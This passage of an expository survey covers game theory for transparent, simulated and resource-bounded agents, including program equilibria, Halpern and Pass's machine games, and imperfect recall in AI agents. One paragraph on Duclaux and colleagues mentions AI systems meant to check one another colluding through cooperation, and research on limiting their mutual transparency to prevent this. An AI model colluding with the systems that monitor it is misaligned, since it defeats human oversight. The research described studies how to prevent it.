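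In this equilibrium, Bobble defects less when simulation is cheaper. The probability that Bobble defects is 1% for every $1,000 that simulation costs. Alice doesn't simulate more often, because she has to keep Bobble indifferent and Bobble's payoffs don't depend on what simulation costs her. Alice walking out is also still an equilibrium, so simulation makes cooperation possible but doesn't ensure it, much like translucency for the firms.

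Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation, if it takes few enough resources, creates an equilibrium that is better for both players in a broad class of games where the only obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust in the player who can be simulated. In other games, simulation can hurt both players. In one of their examples, two people can start a business that gives each a payoff of 100. One of them protects her share with a four-letter password. The other could try to steal it, but a wrong guess would send him to jail, and with 456,976 possible passwords he doesn't try. If he can simulate her choice using few resources, he will steal the money. She expects this and refuses to start the business, so neither earns the 100.

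Kovařík and colleagues say that translucency corresponds to a setting in which each player always performs "free but unreliable simulation" of the other. This describes the firms' situation well if Firm 1 is right about the probability of a leak, because a leak then reveals its plan in the same way as a simulation that works only some of the time. But in Halpern and Pass's model the probability is a belief that need not be accurate, and in Capraro and Halpern's account of the experiments, it is often wrong. Alice's simulation, by contrast, does reveal what the AI will do, and her own incentives determine how likely she is to use it.

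The two models also differ in what a player does with the information. Kovařík and colleagues assume that the simulator always gives a best response to what she learns. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best response is always to defect, so mutual defection is the only outcome even when simulation is free and perfect. Translucent firms can cooperate because each believes that suing would make the other sue too. To cooperate through simulation, a player needs a rule such as copying what the other does, as Oesterheld's program does. The description is right about how information might reach the other player, but it leaves out the beliefs about reactions that make cooperation rational.

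Kovařík and colleagues also cite a later paper by Halpern and Pass on a technical question about randomized strategies. Cooper and colleagues cite neither Halpern nor Pass. Oesterheld and Conitzer worked on both the Kovařík and Cooper papers, so they probably knew the work. Cooper and colleagues may have left it out only because they found the literature on program equilibrium closer to their subject.

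### Programs with partial information

Full access to source code is a strong assumption, and researchers have begun to study how much less would be enough. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), Oesterheld and colleagues give each program only one number, which measures how different the two programs are. They prove that some measure of difference makes an outcome an equilibrium whenever that outcome gives each player more than the other could force her down to. They can choose the measure to suit the outcome, so the theorem doesn't show that a natural measure would be enough.

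Duclaux and colleagues study a more general case in which each program receives a probability distribution over the programs it might be facing. The opponent's program determines this distribution, but the distribution may not identify it. If the distribution is the same for every opposing program, it gives no information about the opponent and the game reduces to the ordinary one. If it always puts probability 1 on the actual program, the model is Tennenholtz's.

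Between these extremes, the result depends on whether the information reveals behavior. Suppose each player can always replace her program with one that looks the same to her opponent but takes whatever action she wants. Duclaux and colleagues prove that the pure equilibria between programs then produce exactly the outcomes of the ordinary game's pure Nash equilibria. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

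Duclaux and colleagues' experiments use a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player −1. The players choose from eight programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot and programs that always cooperate or always defect. A program cooperates if it assigns a probability of at least α, which they call the *caution* parameter, to facing an opponent with which it would cooperate if the opponent's identity were certain. They measure transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a program's information removes, and vary it from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. In one version, programs look alike if they behave alike, and in the other if their code is similar. For each setting, they calculate the equilibria and also simulate populations in which programs that score above average become more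 common.

Full cooperation appears suddenly as transparency rises. With information about behavior and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium is mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium exists and every simulated population reaches it. At a caution of 0.5, the threshold is 0.14 for information about behavior and 0.07 for information about code. At a caution of 1, full cooperation requires full transparency with either kind of information. Below the threshold, populations end in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they cycle.

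These figures come from one small set of programs. They also assume an answer to an unsolved problem about how long certain proofs must be, which affects how DupocBot behaves against two of the other programs. If that assumption is wrong, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold. Duclaux and colleagues are interested in AI systems that are supposed to check one another, where cooperation could amount to collusion and limiting what the systems know about each other might help prevent it.

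Their model resembles the case of limited leakage that Halpern and Pass left for future work, in which switching strategies changes a player's beliefs about the others by at most ε. Setting ε to 0 gives opaque players, and setting it to 1 gives the unrestricted model. Both approaches range from no transparency to full transparency, but their intermediate values measure different things.

In the experiments' prisoner's dilemma, a player gains 1 by defecting and loses 3 if the other player defects. By the calculation used for the firms, cooperating is worthwhile if switching to defection would lower the chance of the other's cooperation by at least 1/3. This figure depends only on the payoffs, whereas the transparency needed for full cooperation rises from 0.14 or 0.07 to 1 as the programs become more cautious. Even high transparency can have no effect. For example, eight programs could be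 divided into four pairs, each with one program that always cooperates and one that always defects. Information that identifies the pair but not the program removes two of the three bits of uncertainty, yet a player can switch from cooperation to defection without being detected. In Halpern and Pass's terms, ε would be 0.

Duclaux and colleagues look for Nash equilibria between programs that carry out their threats automatically, and they don't cite Halpern and Pass. Halpern and Pass leave open which strategies CCBR allows when leakage is limited and a punishment must be rational for the player who carries it out. The experiments by Duclaux and colleagues don't address this question.

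## Games in which thinking has a cost

A player sees a random odd number and must decide whether it is prime. She gets $2 for a right answer, loses $1,000 for a wrong one, and gets $1 for declining to answer. In standard game theory, which ignores the effort of computation, she should work out the answer however long the number is. Most people would do so for 15, but they would decline for a number with hundreds of digits because the work isn't worth an extra dollar. Halpern and Pass use this game to introduce a theory in which declining can be rational.

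### Machine games

In a machine game, each player has a *type*, her private information. In the primality game, her type is the number. The types come from a probability distribution that everyone knows. Each player chooses a Turing machine, which takes her type as input and outputs an action, such as "prime", "composite" or "decline" in the primality game. A *complexity function* assigns a number to each machine and input, such as the running time, the memory used or the size of the program. Player *i*'s payoff is *u*ᵢ(*t*, *a*, *c*), where *t*, *a* and *c* list the types, actions and complexities of all the players. Because *c* includes the other players' complexities, the model also covers quiz shows in which a contestant has to reach the buzzer before her rivals.

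The definition of a Nash equilibrium stays the same, except that players now switch machines and compare expected payoffs before they know their types.

In one version of the primality game, the number lies between 2¹⁰⁰ and 2¹⁰¹. Printing a fixed answer costs nothing, and any longer computation costs $2. Testing whether the number is prime incurs that cost, so a correct answer found by testing is worth $2 − $2 = $0. About 3% of odd numbers of this size are prime, so a machine that always answers "composite" without testing loses about $27 on average, and the best machine always declines to answer.

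### Costly randomness and costly memory

Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium if players may randomize, but a game may have none if randomizing costs extra. In rock-paper-scissors, the winner gets 1, the loser gets −1, and both get 0 for a draw. Without a cost for randomizing, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with probability 1/3. Halpern and Pass charge 1 for a machine that always plays the same move and 2 for a machine that randomizes. Whatever the opponent does, some single move earns at least as much on average as any mixture, and it costs 1 less. So neither player would randomize in equilibrium. But if both play fixed moves, at least one of them could do better by switching, so there is no equilibrium.

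The problem can remain even when randomizing is not directly penalized. Suppose only steps beyond the first 10,000 are penalized. A machine that tosses a fair coin at most *T* times can only produce probabilities of the form *m*/2^*T*, and 1/3 is not one of them. But the players can get very close to 1/3, so an approximate equilibrium exists in which neither could gain more than a tiny amount by switching strategies.

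Halpern and Pass prove that an exact equilibrium exists if randomizing is free, there are finitely many types, and players choose from a finite set of deterministic machines and random mixtures of them. The game's probabilities and payoffs must also be computable. The proof treats each machine as a single strategy, with its average payoff including the cost of computation. This gives an ordinary finite game, which has an equilibrium by Nash's theorem. They then show that some equilibrium uses only computable probabilities, so a Turing machine can carry it out.

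Their second main example is a prisoner's dilemma that two players repeat *N* times. In each round, both players get 3 if both cooperate and −3 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player −5. Payoffs in round *m* are multiplied by δ^*m*, so later rounds count for less. In the ordinary version, both players defect throughout in equilibrium. Defecting is best in the last round, so neither player has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first.

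*Tit for tat* is the strategy of cooperating in the first round and then copying the opponent's previous move. The machine receives that move as input, so it needs no memory. The best reply to tit for tat is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which raises the last payoff from 3 to 5, a gain of 2δ^*N* after discounting. But the player has to count the rounds, which takes memory. If memory costs at least 2δ^*N*, the player does no better by defecting in the last round than by cooperating throughout.

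A player without memory could defect at random and hope to hit the last round. If she defects earlier, she gains 2 but loses at least 6 in the next round, when her opponent retaliates. Halpern and Pass show that defecting at random never benefits her if δ is between 0.5 and 1 and there are more than two rounds. Both players using tit for tat is then an equilibrium, provided that using memory reduces a player's payoff by enough. With δ = 0.9, the reduction has to be about 0.70 in a game of 10 rounds, but only about 0.01 in a game of 50.

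Constant defection also remains an equilibrium, since it needs no memory and is the best reply to itself. Like translucency, costly memory therefore makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

One objection is that a suitable choice of costs can justify almost any behavior. Halpern and Pass concede that any computable combination of strategies is an equilibrium if every alternative has a high enough cost. The explanation of cooperation is therefore only as strong as the evidence that people find it costly to keep count of the rounds. Halpern and Pass suggest an experiment in which players can see how many rounds are left. A change in how people play would be some evidence of such a cost.

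### Choosing a machine before seeing the input

In an ordinary game, a plan that is best before a player learns her type is also best for each type that might occur. This is not true of the primality game. Always declining is the best plan, but if the number is prime, the best machine for that input just prints "prime". Similarly, the policy UDT chooses can differ from what looks best after an observation.

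But the causes are different. In counterfactual mugging, a predictor makes the payoff on tails depend on what the agent would do on heads. In the primality game, the payoff for one number doesn't depend on what the machine would do with another. Printing "prime" does better only because we chose that machine already knowing the answer. If computation didn't lower the payoff, a single machine could give the right answer for every number and this conflict would disappear, but the one in counterfactual mugging would remain.

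### Probabilities for mathematical facts

An agent may be unsure whether one particular number is prime, and she can't get a probability for it by averaging over many numbers. In *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018) represent her uncertainty with states in which the mathematical facts differ. In some of these states, a composite number is prime, or a program halts at a step where it actually keeps running. She can then assign a probability of 2/3 to the number being prime, even though whether it is prime is a fixed fact.

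In their version, a right answer pays $1,000, a wrong one loses $1,000, and passing pays $1. Ignoring computing costs, an agent who is 2/3 sure expects to gain about $333 by answering, and she should answer whenever she is more than 50.05% sure. With the original game's payoffs, she would have to be more than 99.9% sure.

The same approach assigns a value to information that makes a computation easier. Suppose a safe holds a secret worth $1,000,000, and its combination is 40 binary digits long. Learning the first 20 digits reveals nothing about the secret, so this information has no value under the standard calculation. But it cuts the number of combinations to try from about a trillion to about a million. Halpern and colleagues can count this as a benefit because, in their model, computation lowers the agent's utility.

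Alignment researchers study similar questions under the name *logical uncertainty*. The gap Dai left in UDT is one such problem. The impossible states above also resemble the impossible hypotheticals of FDT, but the states represent ignorance of a fact the agent doesn't control. They don't specify what she should suppose about a copy if her own program gave a different output.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a 2020 AI safety research agenda, criticizes the practice of telling agents to use probabilities for the results of unfinished computations, and cites a 2011 paper by Halpern and Pass as an example. It argues that making such estimates obey the laws of probability itself takes computation, so a bounded agent's estimates can't be expected to obey them. ARCHES instead suggests *logical inductors*, a model by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues for forming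 and revising such estimates with limited computing power, but notes that the model doesn't give useful estimates of how much computation a task will need.

This criticism seems right about the cost of forming beliefs, which Halpern and Pass list as an open problem. The criticism doesn't affect the results on rock-paper-scissors and tit for tat, which involve no uncertainty about mathematics.

### Charging for computation and capping it

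DupocBot searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, with no penalty for searching but a fixed limit on the proof's length. Halpern and colleagues trace penalties and limits to two different economists. Ariel Rubinstein penalized players for complexity in 1986, while Abraham Neyman limited complexity in 1985 without penalizing it.

We can write a cap on computation as a charge that is zero up to some point and prohibitive beyond it. Under other charges, the agent weighs the cost of more computation against the stakes. If the prize in the primality game rose from $2 to $2,000, a player charged for each step might start testing numbers she used to decline, while a player already at her cap could not.

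A small charge for computation can also remove an equilibrium. Suppose two designers both submit DupocBot, and each is charged for its proof search. One of them could instead submit a program that always cooperates. Her opponent's DupocBot would easily prove that the program cooperates and would cooperate too, so she would get the same outcome without the charge. Mutual DupocBot is therefore not an equilibrium. Mutual CliqueBot remains one if the charge is small. CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so a program that skipped the comparison to avoid the charge would no longer be a copy and would lose the other's cooperation.

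Lance Fortnow's 2009 paper on program equilibria and discounted computation time connects the two approaches. Work on program equilibria usually assumes that programs can read each other without penalty, and Kovařík and colleagues name Fortnow's paper as the exception. *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time* (2009) applies discounting to games more generally, so that a payoff shrinks as the player takes longer to compute. For example, the game of naming the largest integer ordinarily has no equilibrium, because a player can always name a larger number, but the discounted game has approximate equilibria. The proof ignores computations beyond a certain length because discounting leaves almost nothing of their payoffs, so a steep enough discount works much like a cap on computation time. Machine games can include discounting, since payoffs may depend on complexity in any way, but their machines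 don't read each other's code.

### Agents that have to learn how to choose

The main limit of machine games, as Halpern and Pass acknowledge, is that players are assumed to know the cost of running every machine on every input and to find out which machine is best at no cost. They consider this appropriate for players with enough experience of the game. For other players, they suggest a model in which a player starts with a few machines that she understands. She can choose to think, which may produce new machines or better estimates of how the existing ones perform.

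*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) starts with an agent who has to learn how to choose over a long series of decisions. In each round, she picks an option and estimates her reward. She also considers hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. In the long run, her estimates must not exceed her rewards on average. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than she expects, she must keep testing it by following its recommendations. She may go on rejecting it only if the total by which its rewards fall short of its promises on those tests keeps growing.

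In one example, an agent can take either a known amount *x* between 0 and 1 in each round or the value of a remote binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. The digit is fixed, but we assume that she can't predict it better than chance.

One hypothesis recommends taking *x* and promises a reward of *x*. That promise is always met, so her estimates must eventually be at least *x*. Another recommends taking the digit and promises slightly less than 1/2. That promise is met on average, so her estimates must also approach at least 1/2. Since she may not overestimate, she must earn the larger of *x* and 1/2 on average. She can do this only by taking the digit when *x* is below 1/2 and taking *x* when it is above. She therefore treats the digit like a coin toss, even though no one gave her a probability for it.

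Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent by holding an auction among hypotheses in each round. Each hypothesis recommends an action and bids the reward it predicts. The agent takes the action recommended by the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the actual reward. A hypothesis that keeps bidding too much runs out of money and can no longer win often. In a repeated primality game, with payoffs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, this agent would in the long run earn at least the equivalent of $1 per round, because the hypothesis that recommends declining always receives what it bids. The agent might lose money on many wrong answers before then.

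These agents learn to take one box in Newcomb's problem, because they compare the rewards they received and don't estimate what an option they didn't take would have paid. Two of them can also learn to cooperate almost all the time in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, even though each cares only about the current round. Players in the tit-for-tat result, by contrast, cooperate because they care about later rounds.

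The theory removes the assumption that players already know the best machine, but it guarantees good choices only in the long run. It also requires hypotheses to run within a time limit, instead of lowering the agent's utility for the computation she uses. The agent needs slightly more time than the hypotheses she considers. Oesterheld and colleagues compare their theory with work by Stuart Russell and others on choosing the best program for a limited machine, which they say moves the decision from the agent to her designer. Machine games also move the decision to the designer, though Oesterheld and colleagues don't cite Halpern or Pass.

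### Choosing to forget

A player who uses tit for tat to save memory has chosen not to know which round it is. Halpern and Pass (2019) develop this idea in *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games*, where they treat the internal state of a player's machine as what she knows at that moment. A machine with fewer states can distinguish fewer histories, so a rational player may choose to forget if using more states lowers her payoff, whereas in standard game theory the rules of the game determine what she can remember.

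Forgetting complicates *sequential equilibrium*, a stricter version of Nash equilibrium in which each player's strategy must remain best at every point she could reach. In one example, a player's input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and she chooses between a small machine and a larger one. Before costs, both machines earn 4 on input 1, while on input 0 the small machine earns 2 and the larger one earns 3. The larger machine costs 0.75 on either input.

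| | Input 0 | Input 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Small machine** | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| **Larger machine** | 2.25 | 3.25 | 2.75 |

The small machine is better on average, but once the player has read a 0, she would rather have the larger one. Under *interim* sequential equilibrium, she may then reconsider and count only what happens from there, so the small machine is not an equilibrium. Under *ex ante* sequential equilibrium, she may consider only changes that leave the costs on other inputs as they were. Switching to the larger machine would raise the cost on input 1, so the small machine is an equilibrium of this kind.

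This is a closer parallel to UDT than the primality game is. What the machine does on input 0 lowers the payoff on input 1, and a UDT agent would keep the small machine because it still counts both cases. However, the machine's size links the two cases here, without a predictor.

Halpern and Pass show that the two notions coincide if the cost of a computation depends only on the steps actually taken, as running time does. The primality game has this kind of cost. The conflict there arose because we asked what was best given that the number was prime, a fact the player's machine had not computed.

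### AI agents with imperfect recall

Game theorists say that a player who forgets something she once knew has *imperfect recall*. Kovařík and colleagues cite a 2021 article by Halpern and Pass on sequential equilibrium in games with such players, but only for a kind of randomized strategy. They assume that simulating an AI reveals even the results of its random choices, and suggest that this kind of strategy could let them relax that assumption in future work. They don't use the idea that an agent might forget in order to save computation.

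*Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives other reasons why an AI might forget. A driving assistant may have to judge a driver's skill without being allowed to store data about her. An AI tested in simulation may later have to act without knowing what it did in the test. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) adds a medical system that looks for blood donors and deletes what it learned about unsuitable patients. In these cases, the designer or a privacy rule imposes the forgetting, whereas in a machine game the player chooses it because memory is costly.

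Tewolde and colleagues also use CDT and evidential decision theory. In one of their games, a driver passes three junctions that look alike and can't remember whether she has passed any before. She gets 6 if she exits at the third and nothing otherwise. If she continues with probability *c* at each junction, her expected payoff is 6*c*²(1 − *c*), which reaches its maximum of about 0.89 when *c* is 2/3.

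Suppose she plans always to exit. Under CDT, she considers continuing this once and still exiting at the next junction. This earns nothing, so she has no reason to change her plan. Under evidential decision theory, she assumes that she would choose the same way at every junction, so continuing with probability 2/3 looks better. Her choices at the other junctions play the same role as the twin's choice in the prisoner's dilemma.

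Tewolde and colleagues recommend an "ex ante" perspective for AI agents. They measure the gain from a change by its effect on the expected payoff from the start of the game, so a change at a rarely reached point counts for little. Halpern and Pass use the term differently, to limit which changes a player may consider. Tewolde and colleagues do not cite Halpern or Pass, but they do cite the paper by Kovařík and colleagues, which shares two authors with their own.

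They also find that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, equilibria based on CDT are in general easier to compute than those based on evidential decision theory. They leave open whether this makes CDT more suitable for agents with limited computing power. Machine games in their present form can't be used to settle this, because they reduce a player's utility for running a machine but not for working out which one to run.
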